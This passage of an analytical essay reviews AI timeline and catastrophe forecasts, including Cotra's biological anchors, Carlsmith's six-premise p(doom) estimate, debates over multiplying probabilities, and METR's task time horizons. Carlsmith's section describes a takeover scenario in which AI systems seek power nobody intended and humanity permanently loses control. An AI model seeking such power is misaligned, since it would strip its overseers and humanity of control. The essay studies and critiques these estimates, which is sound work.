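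Karnofsky's *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* develops this reading. Karnofsky thinks the report can limit the range of reasonable opinion, but he concedes that developers almost certainly will not build transformative AI by blind trial and error on very long tasks, and that compute is probably not the only obstacle. He also concedes that the report's model leaves out factors that are "almost certain to be significant", whereas a climate model tries to include every major factor that could affect the temperature.

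| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he could sympathise with |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | at least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | about 67% | 33% to 90% |

He reasons that by 2060 developers will be "swimming in compute" and will have had forty years to solve the other problems, so he would be mildly surprised if they had failed. On most topics, he would translate that into a 60% to 65% chance of success. Here he lowers it to 50%, because he thinks people who predict something so large bear a burden of proof. The compute model is one input to that figure, and may not be the largest.

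The upper limit holds only if the brute-force route would work given enough money. Yudkowsky and Karnofsky disagreed about whether it would, and both relied on little more than intuition. Yudkowsky thought it probably would not. He guessed that a network of GPT-3's type, scaled up to Cotra's size, would level off not far beyond GPT-3, but that guess now looks wrong. Karnofsky thought that methods not too different from those of the day would probably work after decades of refinement.

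Jennifer Lin's 2022 review of the report questioned even the evolution anchor, which looks like the safest limit because evolution did produce minds. To repeat what evolution did, a programmer has to specify a space of possible designs to search. Lin argued that nobody knows how to specify one that a computer could search efficiently and that contains a design capable of becoming AGI. Without such a space, a search using 10^41 operations might never find one of those designs.

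A commenter on *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* who had worked on language benchmarks raised a more practical objection. The commenter argued that language models could use more compute because people had already written an enormous amount of text for them to predict. For many other abilities, nobody knew what the training data should look like or how to tell whether a model had learned the right thing. Karnofsky called this one of the most compelling objections to the report, and stronger than the points Yudkowsky had concentrated on. He replied that several decades is a long time, and that once compute was plentiful, people would put money and effort into data instead.

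Even if the upper limit holds, it cannot support the other side of Karnofsky's table. The cost of one expensive route limits how late AI might come, but does not rule out AI coming early by a cheaper one. Karnofsky's ceiling of 50% for 2036 depends mostly on how many uncertain things would have to go right in fifteen years. He tells Yudkowsky that anyone who expects AI soon for reasons unrelated to biology will find no argument in the report for changing their mind, so for that reader the likelihood ratio is about 1.

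Cotra saw a case for treating her probabilities as underestimates, for the reason Karnofsky gives, but she also saw distortions that pushed them the other way. She called the result a "rough central estimate", and wrote that in doing so she was "mentally running together a large cloud of heterogeneous considerations". Karnofsky is right that Yudkowsky's imaginary Open Philanthropy assumes much more about deep learning than the report does. But Cotra published a median and recommended reading it as one, and most people repeated the median.

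### Thirty years from whenever you ask

The writer Charles Platt once joked that any forecast puts strong AI thirty years after the date of the forecast. Cotra's 2020 report gave 2050. Yudkowsky took this match as a sign that the modeller's sense of a reasonable answer had influenced the values chosen for the free parameters. In his imagined dialogue with Open Philanthropy, when it mentions its halving time for algorithms, he says he had been wondering which "tunable underdetermined parameters" had produced thirty years so exactly.

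If Platt's law were strictly true, a thirty-year forecast would not be evidence, because forecasters would make it whatever the facts were. The research group AI Impacts had collected past predictions, and Matthew Barnett plotted them against the line the law implies. He thought the law held up fairly well for something said half in jest. Karnofsky disagreed, and suspected that a trend line fitted to the data would put a 2020 forecast more than thirty years out. Barnett fitted one by ordinary least squares and found that Karnofsky was right. Barnett then removed every prediction of a date after 2100, a step he said he chose "super arbitrarily", and the remaining predictions fit Platt's law much better, with a median forecast 25 years ahead.

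That second result is weak support, because very distant dates are among the forecasts that don't fit the law, so dropping them was bound to help. Astral Codex Ten concludes from the same data that the typical forecast date has moved forward by about a year per year since 1960, though not obviously since 1980. Some of the best-known forecasts were not for thirty years. Moravec's 2010 was 22 years away when he published it, and so was the 2023 that Kurzweil gave in 2001 for a $1,000 computer to match a brain. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge did say "within thirty years" in 1993, but he cited Platt in the same speech and may have been joking. The data fit a loose habit of saying "a few decades", much like the moving horizon of 15 to 25 years that Sarma and colleagues describe. That habit is a reason to discount a thirty-year forecast, but it doesn't show that Cotra's came from habit.

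In Yudkowsky's dialogue, the imaginary Open Philanthropy defends its method by saying that it would also have pointed to about 2050 if applied in earlier years. A method that gives the same year whenever it is used does not follow Platt's law, so this would be a good defence if it were true. But the 2020 method relies on neural network experiments that nobody had run in 1990, and Karnofsky himself says that a similar estimate would have made little sense then because there was too little information. Anyone who now calculated an estimate for 1990 would be using hindsight to choose which quantity to calculate.

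Karnofsky instead answered that the old forecasts were rather good. He put even odds on AI of this kind arriving by about 2060, which would make Moravec's prediction of 2010 to 2020 a few decades early. He found that impressive, given that most people in 1988 thought nothing of the sort was close enough to bother about. If AI came between 2025 and 2040, as Yudkowsky seemed to expect, Moravec's prediction would look better still. This weakens the argument that Cotra's report must be bad because it resembles Moravec's forecast. But it is poor evidence for the method, because it assumes a forecast of when AI will arrive, which is the point in dispute. Moravec also left out the cost of training, so he could have come close by luck.

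### What other people got from the same spreadsheet

Alexander made up an example to show how easily someone can tune a model of this kind. A Victorian scientist wants to predict the first spaceship. He notices that the moon travels through space, so he estimates when ships will be as big as the moon. Ships have doubled in length from 100 to 200 metres in fifteen years, and the moon is 350,000 metres across (on Alexander's deliberately bad estimate), so ships need 10.8 more doublings. The scientist decides that the latest ship is an outlier, lengthens the doubling time to 18 years, and arrives at 2052. He would have got 2020 if he had kept the fifteen years he measured.

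Cotra's spreadsheet is a great deal better founded than that, but it too gives different people very different dates.

| Who chose the inputs | Main changes | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | none | about 2050 |
| Alexander, 2022 | Spending capped at 0.1% of output, slower hardware, faster algorithms, other weights | about 2065 |
| Superforecasters, 2022, through Hadshar | Much slower growth in spending, also other hardware and algorithm forecasts | about 2090 |
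| Daniel Kokotajlo, as he recalls | Every parameter set to his own best guess | about 2030 |

Alexander thought his changes "don't really do much", but the model is more sensitive to its inputs than that suggests, because his changes move the date in opposite directions. With Cotra's inputs, the simplified arithmetic for the medium horizon anchor gives 2048 or 2049. Alexander's slower hardware alone moves the date to 2052 or 2053, his lower spending alone moves it to 2053, and his faster algorithms alone bring it forward to about 2044. All three together give 2062.

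A spread from 2030 to 2090 shows that the parameters can be set to produce thirty years, or nearly any other forecast a person might find plausible. It doesn't show whether people choose the date first. When Kokotajlo described his experience with the spreadsheet in a later online discussion, a critic asked why he did not admit that the intuition comes first and the parameters afterwards. Kokotajlo answered that playing with the model had changed his intuitions, although he found it hard to be sure. He agreed that people tend to fit models to their intuitions, and said he used the model partly to express and refine his own.

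According to Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, the blogger Nostalgebraist made a more specific complaint, that the whole model amounted to an assumption that Moore's law, the long fall in the price of computation, would continue. If it does, somebody can eventually afford any amount of compute, even enough to simulate evolution. Alexander objected that this was one background assumption among many, and that the model was still useful for turning it into a date.

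The medium horizon anchor partly supports both of them. Between 2025 and 2049, cheaper hardware multiplies what a developer can do by about 800, larger budgets by about 500, and better algorithms by about 250. Moore's law therefore accounts for a little over a third of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. But the other two gains are capped. If hardware prices had stopped falling in 2025, and algorithms had improved by the full thousandfold that Cotra allowed for this anchor, the training run would still cost $75 trillion. The model's spending limit reaches only about $2.2 trillion in 2100. Without Moore's law, the model's central case doesn't happen this century, and the larger anchors are even further out of reach.

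Marius Hobbhahn, who later led the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, noticed that the model uses single fixed numbers for several of its most important inputs. It has a probability distribution covering many orders of magnitude for the compute requirement, but only one value each for the halving times for hardware prices and algorithms. Hobbhahn concluded that the forecast was overconfident, because any error in a halving time compounds over decades. The published curve leaves out Cotra's doubt about the growth rates, including the one she said she had thought about least, but it looks broad enough that a reader could easily assume it covers everything she was unsure about.

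### Caveats and authority

Cotra had warned readers about nearly all of this, but Yudkowsky thought the warnings made matters worse. He wrote that showing readers a long report with several alternative calculations and a frank list of ways it could be wrong "is probably going to cause them to give more authority to the whole thing". The only caveat he would have accepted was that the uncertainty was so great that the exercise was worthless.

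Part of his case is statistical. *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors*, a 2026 essay on LessWrong, explains it using rough estimates made by multiplying several guesses together. If there are five guesses and each is wrong by a factor of two, the errors partly cancel, and the answer is typically wrong by a factor of about 4.6. If one of the five has no connection with reality, the answer is unreliable however good the other four are. Averaging several methods helps when each is a noisy measurement of the same thing. Cotra's anchors are rival guesses about which quantity is relevant, so their average is only as good as the process that produced the list.

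Alexander was uneasy that four of the six anchors gave dates within twenty years of 2050, two of them by quite exotic reasoning. Such agreement would appear even if every anchor were wrong, though it can be interpreted as a sign that every method was finding the truth. All the anchors share the same forecasts of hardware prices and spending, and several share the same estimate of the brain's computing power. Affordable compute in the model also grows so fast that requirements many orders of magnitude apart are met within a few decades of each other.

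The rest of Yudkowsky's case is about how readers respond to the forecast. One of his characters, Humbali, insists that anybody who might be wrong should move towards Open Philanthropy's forecast, because it is broad and therefore humble. Yudkowsky answers with a forecast whose median is 50,000 years away. It is far broader than Cotra's, yet it implies a probability of only about 1% that AGI arrives in the next thousand years, which is an extremely confident claim. A broad forecast is still a claim about the world, and someone who rejects the reasoning behind it need not move towards it. Yudkowsky made clear that Open Philanthropy had never argued like Humbali, but he had met one person in effective altruism, the movement around such foundations, who was puzzled and even offended that he had not shifted towards its numbers.

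One offended acquaintance is weak evidence for a general effect, and Karnofsky disputed that Open Philanthropy had promoted the report as "Very Serious". He wrote that the foundation had only posted a draft for comment and had never pushed for anyone to treat it as a fancy report. His reply addresses the foundation's conduct, but Yudkowsky's claim was about the effect of the report's form on readers, which could be strong even if nobody intended it.

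A comment under *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* adds that any bureaucracy can obtain 169 pages of equations and graphs to support a conclusion that doesn't shock it. If so, the existence of those pages is almost no evidence for the conclusion. Their contents may still be useful. Nostalgebraist and Hobbhahn could find the weak inputs because Cotra had written down where each came from and how little she trusted some of them. But that much detail can also persuade a hurried reader that someone else has already checked the model.

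### An open defence of the report as persuasion

One reader of Yudkowsky's essay accepted most of it but still defended the report, arguing that it could change the minds of some well-informed people. These people think AI will need at least as much computation as the brain or evolution used, and guess that this is a century or more away. A careful report could persuade them to expect AI sooner by showing that that much computation was closer than they thought. The reader conceded that the same figures might provide almost no relevant evidence to somebody who already had the right kind of uncertainty. The reader also saw a use for Platt's law. Weights tuned to give a respectable median would keep the report within the range of opinions that people were willing to discuss, while the wide distribution would let them take earlier dates seriously.

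The defence conflates two ways of changing someone's mind. Suppose a person expects AI after 2100 because they believe nobody could afford a brain-sized training run before then. A calculation that puts the affordable date near 2050 corrects that premise, so it is evidence, and they should move their forecast earlier, perhaps by a lot. But a median is not evidence if the weights were chosen to make it sound acceptable, because it would have come out the same whatever the truth was. The reader offered no evidence that Cotra had done this, and she says she set the weights by judgement.

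Somebody replied that the report was directly useful and didn't need to be justified as persuasion. They argued that a person who had no idea whether AGI was one year away or 10,000 would learn a lot from the figures for a brain and for all of evolution, even without knowing how efficiently engineers would use computation. The original reader largely agreed about that case, and thought that anyone who knew nothing would do well to start from Open Philanthropy's distribution. The report was therefore considerable evidence for someone with no view, or with a mistaken view about costs, but almost none for Yudkowsky.

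Karnofsky said that Cotra's work had lengthened his own timeline, by showing him that some brain-based arguments for early AI were weaker than he had thought, and that it had probably shortened other people's. Shifts in both directions could mean that readers were responding to the report's content, but readers who simply trusted the report would also have moved towards 2050 from both sides. To tell the two apart, one would have to know which arguments each reader had changed their mind about, as Karnofsky could at least say of himself.

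### A small update and a large one

The report barely changed Alexander's forecast, though he said he was not making "an update of literally zero". Before reading it he had relied on the forecasting site Metaculus and a survey of AI researchers, whose forecasts he summarised as 2040-something and 2060-something respectively. Cotra's estimate was 2050-something, about the average of what he already believed. A result that agrees with someone's median can still justify more confidence in it, but Alexander doubted that anybody keeps the exact shape of a probability distribution in their head.

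Cotra moved much further, bringing her own median forward to about 2040 by 2022, according to Astral Codex Ten. It would be useful to know whether she did so because of the model's output or in direct response to two years of progress in AI.

The date fits either explanation. On the simplified arithmetic, the largest affordable training run in 2040 is about two hundred times too small for the medium horizon anchor. A modeller could close that gap by cutting the typical horizon from 8.8 hours to about two and a half minutes, or by assuming that better algorithms halve the compute requirement every 14 months and raising the ceiling on their total gains. The first change would be almost entirely a matter of opinion. The second would bring the halving time close to the 16 months in Cotra's best data, which she had seen in 2020 when she deliberately assumed slower progress.

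The spreadsheet has no direct input for what AI systems can do. Someone impressed by a new language model can enter that impression only by changing a judgement, for example by giving more weight to short horizons. If new systems changed Cotra's forecast, the evidence came from those systems, and the spreadsheet recorded its effect on her. The spreadsheet contributed more if she was responding to new measurements of hardware or algorithms, because it converted those measurements into forecast dates.

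Either way, the revision fits poorly with the strictest version of Platt's law. A forecaster who always predicts a date thirty years away would have said 2052 in 2022, but Cotra's new date was eighteen years away.

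## 2021 to 2026: probabilities of catastrophe and the charge of false precision

The most influential attempt to estimate the probability that advanced AI will cause a catastrophe came from Joe Carlsmith, whose survey of the brain's computation Cotra had used for her anchors. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Carlsmith described a scenario in which people build AI systems that make their own plans, some of these systems seek power that nobody meant them to have, and humanity permanently loses control of its future. He split the scenario into six premises, gave each a probability and multiplied them to get about 5% by 2070. Estimates of this kind are nicknamed p(doom).

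### Carlsmith's six premises

The calculation concerns what Carlsmith calls APS systems, which are AIs that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, persuasion or military strategy. They also make and carry out plans, and they understand what they would gain from having power over people. Each probability in the table is conditional on all the premises above it being true.

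| Premise (by 2070) | Probability | Running product | Why it might be false |
|---|---|---|---|
| APS systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | AI progress may be too slow |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | Collections of specialised systems may do the work instead |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% | Training against power-seeking may work, and tests may expose most failures |
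| Some of them seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | Smaller accidents may have prompted people to act |
| This grows until almost all humans lose power for good | 40% | 5.4% | The world may respond in time, since $1 trillion is only about six Hurricane Katrinas |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe, one that ruins humanity's long-term prospects | 95% | 5.1% | The future the AI systems create might be a good one |

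The 65% in the top row draws partly on Open Philanthropy's work on timelines, so the date of advanced AI is one of the six factors. It doesn't affect the result very much, since someone who was certain that APS systems would be affordable by 2070, and accepted the other five figures, would get 8% instead of 5%.

The six figures are Carlsmith's judgments, not measurements. He gives reasons for each, but he calls the result "highly-unstable" and says his central estimate moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

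Small changes are enough to move it a long way. Suppose a reader leaves the last premise alone and lowers each of the others by ten percentage points:

0.55 × 0.70 × 0.30 × 0.55 × 0.30 × 0.95 = 1.8%

Raising them by ten points instead gives

0.75 × 0.90 × 0.50 × 0.75 × 0.50 × 0.95 = 12%

The second answer is more than six times the first. It would be hard to show that the chance of safe systems being much harder to build is 40% rather than 50%, and the calculation contains five such judgements.

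In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. The note gives no new probabilities for the premises, so readers cannot tell which part of the argument he now found stronger. Raising each probability by ten percentage points would more than account for the change. Readers who trust Carlsmith's judgement have some reason to worry more, but the note gives others no new argument to assess.

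### Do more stages mean a smaller number?

Yudkowsky had objected to this way of estimating long before Carlsmith used it. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave each a probability of 50%, and multiplied them to get about 2%. Trump had passed four of the stages by the time Yudkowsky wrote *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance that Trump would pass the last two, while prediction markets put his chance at 74%.

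Yudkowsky blames three mistakes. People fail to imagine how much they would have learned if the earlier stages had happened. For example, a Trump who has already won four rounds is a stronger candidate than the one Silver had in mind. People also forget that an outcome may come about in other ways. And they avoid extreme probabilities, which matters more the more stages there are. If ten stages each have a true probability of 99%, the outcome has a probability of about 90%, but a cautious person who says 90% for each stage will get about 35%.

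Yudkowsky's worst example was an estimate by the programmer Jeff Kaufman of the chance that cryonics, freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them, would work. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, answered that each of his probabilities already assumed success at the earlier stages, as a footnote had said. He agreed that those successes are very hard to imagine properly, and that this is a reason to trust such estimates less. But he defended the method, which businesses use to predict how many people will become customers, and he thought it did much better there than guessing the total directly. That example favors the method, because a business can count how many people get through each step, whereas nobody can do that for Carlsmith's premises.

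Carlsmith knew about the objection and rewrote his argument with three premises. He gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again multiply to about 5%. He doubted that this did much to remove the bias, since by then he was used to thinking in six steps. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky's organisation, provides a better test. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares agreed that the risk was at least 5% but thought the number much too low. His own version also had three steps, at 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. That is about seventeen times Carlsmith's three-step answer, so most of their disagreement must come from what they believe about AI rather than from the number of steps.

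Soares also thought Carlsmith should have split up survival rather than catastrophe, because survival needs many things to go right. If it depends on six things and each has an 80% chance, humanity has only a 26% chance of surviving. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes a related way to push an estimate up by listing many separate routes to the same outcome. Ten independent routes with a 10% chance each make the outcome 65% likely. Middling guesses can therefore produce a low or high p(doom), depending on what the author chooses to list.

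The main advantage of splitting an estimate into stages is that people can examine each one separately. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) sorts the evidence under claims that closely follow Carlsmith's premises. Open Philanthropy recommended a $231,000 contract for superforecasters to review Carlsmith's report and give their own probabilities. His *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* links to the individual reviews, so readers can see where each forecaster disagrees with him. A commenter on *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, an attack on a blogger's optimistic multi-stage estimate, said critics should dispute the particular stage they think is wrong.

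That demand is fair when one figure is badly off, but it is harder to meet if every figure is slightly too low, as Yudkowsky's account predicts. As the ten-point example shows, the product can be less than half what it should be even when no single premise looks unreasonable.

### One survey, several headlines

In 2022 the Future Fund, a charitable fund, offered prizes for essays that changed its views on AI. Its central estimate was a 15% chance of catastrophe if AGI was invented, and it gave 3% as an example of an estimate that would make it change direction. In his contest entry, *'Dissolving' AI Risk* (2022), the health economist Alex Bates argued that Carlsmith and his reviewers were wrong to multiply single-number estimates when they were unsure of every one.

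Bates surveyed 42 readers of Astral Codex Ten, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, using questions adapted from Carlsmith's premises. He assumed that AGI would be invented and added a question about whether anyone would deliberately order it to do harm. Multiplying the average answers gave 18.7%. He then had a computer pick one respondent's answer to each question at random, multiply the six, and repeat this 5,000 times. His headline figure from those runs was 1.6%.

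The risk was below 3% in about half the runs and 50% or more in about one in twenty. Low answers affect the product more than high ones, because a single answer of 10% cuts it to a tenth and no other answer can exceed 100% to offset that. This part of the essay is sound, but the step from there to 1.6% depends on which average Bates used.

He used the geometric mean of odds, which converts each probability to odds, averages the odds on a logarithmic scale, and converts the result back to a probability. If the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 20%, the ordinary mean is about 10% and the geometric mean of odds is about 1.6%. Over many such cases, catastrophe would happen about 10% of the time, so a person who can't tell which case they are in should bet as if the risk were 10%. The geometric mean describes a typical case. Forecasters have good reasons to use it to pool several people's estimates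 of one event, but pooling estimates is different from averaging over possible levels of risk.

The ordinary mean of Bates's 5,000 results was 9.6%. The original figure of 18.7% was higher because Bates had also used the geometric mean of odds to average the answers to each question, which gave higher averages than the ordinary mean would have. Allowing for uncertainty did not cause the difference, because when the answers come from independent draws, the mean of the products equals the product of the means, apart from random error.

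Another problem with his random draws is that they mixed different people's answers, which hides any tendency for people who are optimistic about one step to be optimistic about the rest. In the discussion of his essay, Bates recalculated with each person's answers kept together.

| How the six answers are combined | Ordinary mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Each answer from a random respondent | 9.6% | 1.6% |
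| Each respondent's own answers kept together | 17.3% | 2.3% |

The highest figure is more than ten times the lowest, although all the figures come from the same answers. Bates said that he only weakly preferred the geometric mean and that the spread of results mattered more than any average. He recommended finding out whether the world is high-risk or low-risk, starting with whether people could contain an AI that was trying to take power.

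*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability of extinction or similar disempowerment. The median estimate was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. Both figures are accurate, so a campaigner can quote the mean and an opponent can quote the median.

### Numbers without a method

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), see a more basic problem than the choice of average. They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom because of a risk owes them an explanation of how the risk was estimated. A forecaster could justify an estimate by counting similar past events, deducing it from a reliable theory, or pointing to a record of accurate forecasts, but they argue that none of these methods works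 for existential risk from AI.

An insurer can estimate a driver's risk by counting accidents among similar drivers. For AI catastrophe, people have suggested comparisons with the extinction of animal species and with the industrial revolution, but Narayanan and Kapoor say that neither helps predict whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Asteroids have never caused a human extinction either, but theory helps astronomers estimate the risk. They can extrapolate from thousands of observed small impacts to the frequency of large ones, and physics helps them estimate how large an impact would ruin agriculture worldwide. The nearest equivalent for AI in the essay is the comparison with the brain's computation, but Narayanan and Kapoor call its assumptions far more tenuous than those about asteroids and point out that it doesn't address loss of control.

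More surprisingly, they argue that a good record on elections and wars is very little evidence of whether someone exaggerates tiny risks. If two forecasters knew the true probability of everything, but one never went below 1%, that forecaster would give 1% for a one-in-a-million disaster, an error of ten thousandfold. Yet it would take about a hundred million forecasts under the usual scoring rules, or a trillion under a rule that squares the errors, to show reliably which of the two was better. This matters less for a dispute between 5% and 50%, because ordinary records can reveal bad habits at probabilities that large, if the skill carries over to AI.

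Estimates vary widely, and there is no way to tell which forecasters are good. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the middle half of AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The participants had spent months trying to persuade one another, but few had changed their minds. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, cites one researcher's estimate of 99% and another's of effectively zero. Field also surveyed 111 AI experts and found that their opinions fell into two clusters, one treating AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent.

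Agreement among forecasts would also be weak evidence that they are accurate. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 language models to the 2023 survey question. Their median estimate was 10%, and nine in ten estimates fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, while the researchers' answers had ranged from 0% to 100%. But language models learn from much of the same human writing, so their estimates are far from independent.

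Narayanan and Kapoor call this "pseudo-quantification". Experts turn vague fears into precise-looking numbers, and policymakers turn the numbers back into vague fears. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, baffled experts by citing her p(doom) of 15% as a sign of optimism. The numbers can give the fears authority, because people are used to numbers that come from a method. The essay supports this claim with examples, not an experiment. People certainly do use the numbers this way. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues for a treaty partly by quoting the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio's 20% and the 10% to 25% of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, without any calculation behind either.

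The charge of false precision is stronger against a bare figure than against Carlsmith's report, which consists mostly of reasons. The quality of those reasons doesn't depend on whether anyone multiplies probabilities at the end. Carlsmith says he gave numbers mainly because readers would have learned even less about what he thought from phrases like "significant risk".

### Accountability, and uncertainty in both directions

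Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting site Metaculus, made a similar point in her reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. She argued that people make claims about the future all the time, and that words such as "unlikely" mean very different things to different listeners. A stated probability lets others see how much someone has changed their mind and whether they were right. Her example was a Metaculus question on whether Russia would invade Ukraine, which it did on 24 February 2022. The forecasters' combined estimate rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 45% in late January and 70% by 11 February, while news outlets were still publishing confident articles on both sides.

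That question was answered within eleven weeks, but a forecast of extinction will never have an answer anyone can use, so Hickman's case for AI depends on nearer events. She imagines an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day. Someone who had thought this very unlikely might raise their p(doom) from one in a million to one in a thousand, while someone who had expected it might go from 10% to 10.2%. Asking people in advance what would change their minds, and by how much, would show what their figures are based on.

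She also thinks that people who are repeatedly surprised by AI progress deserve less trust when they dismiss the risk. This is reasonable up to a point, but a good record of forecasting progress mainly shows that someone can predict when capabilities will arrive. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, which brought together people with high and low estimates of the risk, found that progress in many AI capabilities was not a strong crux between them, so the two sides could agree about next year's systems and still disagree about the danger.

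A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay asked how they can say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase the risk if nobody can estimate that risk. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that would help even if the risk is negligible, and the reader also asked why policies shouldn't have to help if the risk is high. They reply that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict freedom. That is a defensible principle about what governments may do, but it isn't evidence that the risk is low or that restrictions would increase it.

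Some of the scatter also arises because the estimates are for different questions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that a single probability can be informative if its author states the period, outcome and assumptions, but that otherwise its precision can hide what people disagree about. Carlsmith's 5% is for permanent loss of human power by 2070 and allows for the chance that nobody builds the systems in question. Bates's 1.6% assumes that AGI is invented and has no deadline. The superforecasters' 0.38% is for extinction by 2100.

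### Belief and plausibility

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes keeping numerical forecasts but asking for more than one number. Lohn's example is a six-sided die with three faces hidden. Of the three visible faces, one has a star and two are blank. Only one face definitely has a star, so Belief, the extent to which the evidence supports a star, is 1/6. As many as four faces could have one, so Plausibility is 4/6. Someone who has to name a single probability might say 1/3, the share of stars among the visible faces. The gap between Belief and Plausibility measures ignorance, which a single probability does not show.

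Lohn splits an expert's opinion on AI catastrophe into three parts that add up to 1: certainty of catastrophe (C), certainty of no catastrophe (N) and ignorance (I). Belief is C, Plausibility is C + I, and the probability is C / (C + N). An expert who says 25% might mean [C, N, I] = [0.25, 0.75, 0], which describes a well-understood risk, or [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], which describes an almost complete lack of evidence. In the study of people with high and low estimates, the concerned group said 25% and the sceptics 0.1%. Lohn shows that both groups could have the same Belief in catastrophe, 0.0005, and differ only in how much evidence they saw against it.

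The brief also gives rules for combining experts' judgments. Suppose one expert assigns a weight of 15% to catastrophe and another assigns 20%. If both assign the rest to ignorance, only the weight where both are ignorant, 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68, doesn't support catastrophe, so their combined Belief in catastrophe is 0.32. If they instead assign the rest to safety, they agree on catastrophe with weight 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03, agree on safety with weight 0.68, and contradict each other with weight 0.29. Dempster's rule drops the contradiction and rescales the rest, giving a Belief in catastrophe of 0.03 / 0.71, or 4.2%. Yager's rule counts the contradiction as ignorance, giving a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%.

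So the same two statements can produce a Belief from 3% to 32%, depending on what the experts meant and which rule the analyst uses. Lohn admits this is an important shortcoming. Both rules also assume the experts are independent. For experts who have read the same papers, he suggests a method that works more like an average.

Lohn's method for discounting an expert who may be unreliable is easy to apply to Carlsmith's 5%. Taken at face value, the opinion is [0.05, 0.95, 0]. An analyst who considers it 30% reliable multiplies the first two numbers by 0.3 and assigns the remaining 0.7 to ignorance, which gives [0.015, 0.285, 0.7].

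| Reliability given to the 5% estimate | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 60% | 3% | 43% | 5% |
| 30% | 1.5% | 71.5% | 5% |
| 10% | 0.5% | 90.5% | 5% |

The table shows how little anyone may know, which "about 5%" conceals. But the reliability figure is a free parameter that nobody knows how to measure. Plausibility also rises as the evidence gets worse, so when the only estimate is nearly worthless, a campaigner could truthfully announce that catastrophe is 90.5% plausible. Lohn expects that "alarmingly large plausibility numbers" may lead to more aggressive policy, and he says he is moving away from probability more to improve communication than to improve accuracy.

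He advises policymakers who get a probability from an expert to also ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen, and how strong the evidence is that it won't. They can ask both questions without doing this arithmetic.

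## 2025 and 2026: extrapolating the length of tasks that AI can finish

Cotra's spreadsheet had no direct input for what AI systems could do. In 2025 METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, published a way to measure this in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). The paper gave each system a time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the system completes half the time. It found that the horizon of the leading systems had doubled about every seven months since 2019. People often cited the paper's graph in arguments about how near advanced AI is, and the AI 2027 scenario extrapolated its curve.

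### From tasks to a trend line

Kwa and colleagues used 170 tasks from three sets. Most of the longer ones came from HCAST, a collection of 97 software tasks that take people between a minute and 30 hours. RE-Bench added seven machine learning problems of eight hours each. The remaining 66 were new single-step tasks of 1 to 30 seconds, added so that the test could also measure models from before 2023. The tasks range from identifying which of four files is a shell script, which takes three seconds, to making a stock-trading simulator run thirty times faster, which takes eight hours.

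METR hired professionals with an average of about five years' experience to attempt the tasks, and used more than 800 of their attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. METR's researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks that had no human timings. Each AI system tried each task about eight times.

Success becomes less likely as tasks get longer, and the researchers fitted a curve to that decline for each system:

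probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is how long the task takes people, and h and β come from the fit. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the probability of success is 50%, so h is the time horizon. The parameter β sets how steeply that probability falls as tasks get longer.

The curve for OpenAI's GPT-5 is an example. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, gives the model's horizon as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. Those two points determine the whole curve (β is about 0.8), and the other figures below follow from it.

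| Task length for a person | 30 seconds | 25 minutes | 2 hours 17 minutes | 8 hours | 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success the curve predicts for GPT-5 | 99% | 80% | 50% | 26% | 9% |

The values at the ends of that table are too uncertain to take literally. METR explains on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that it does not report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

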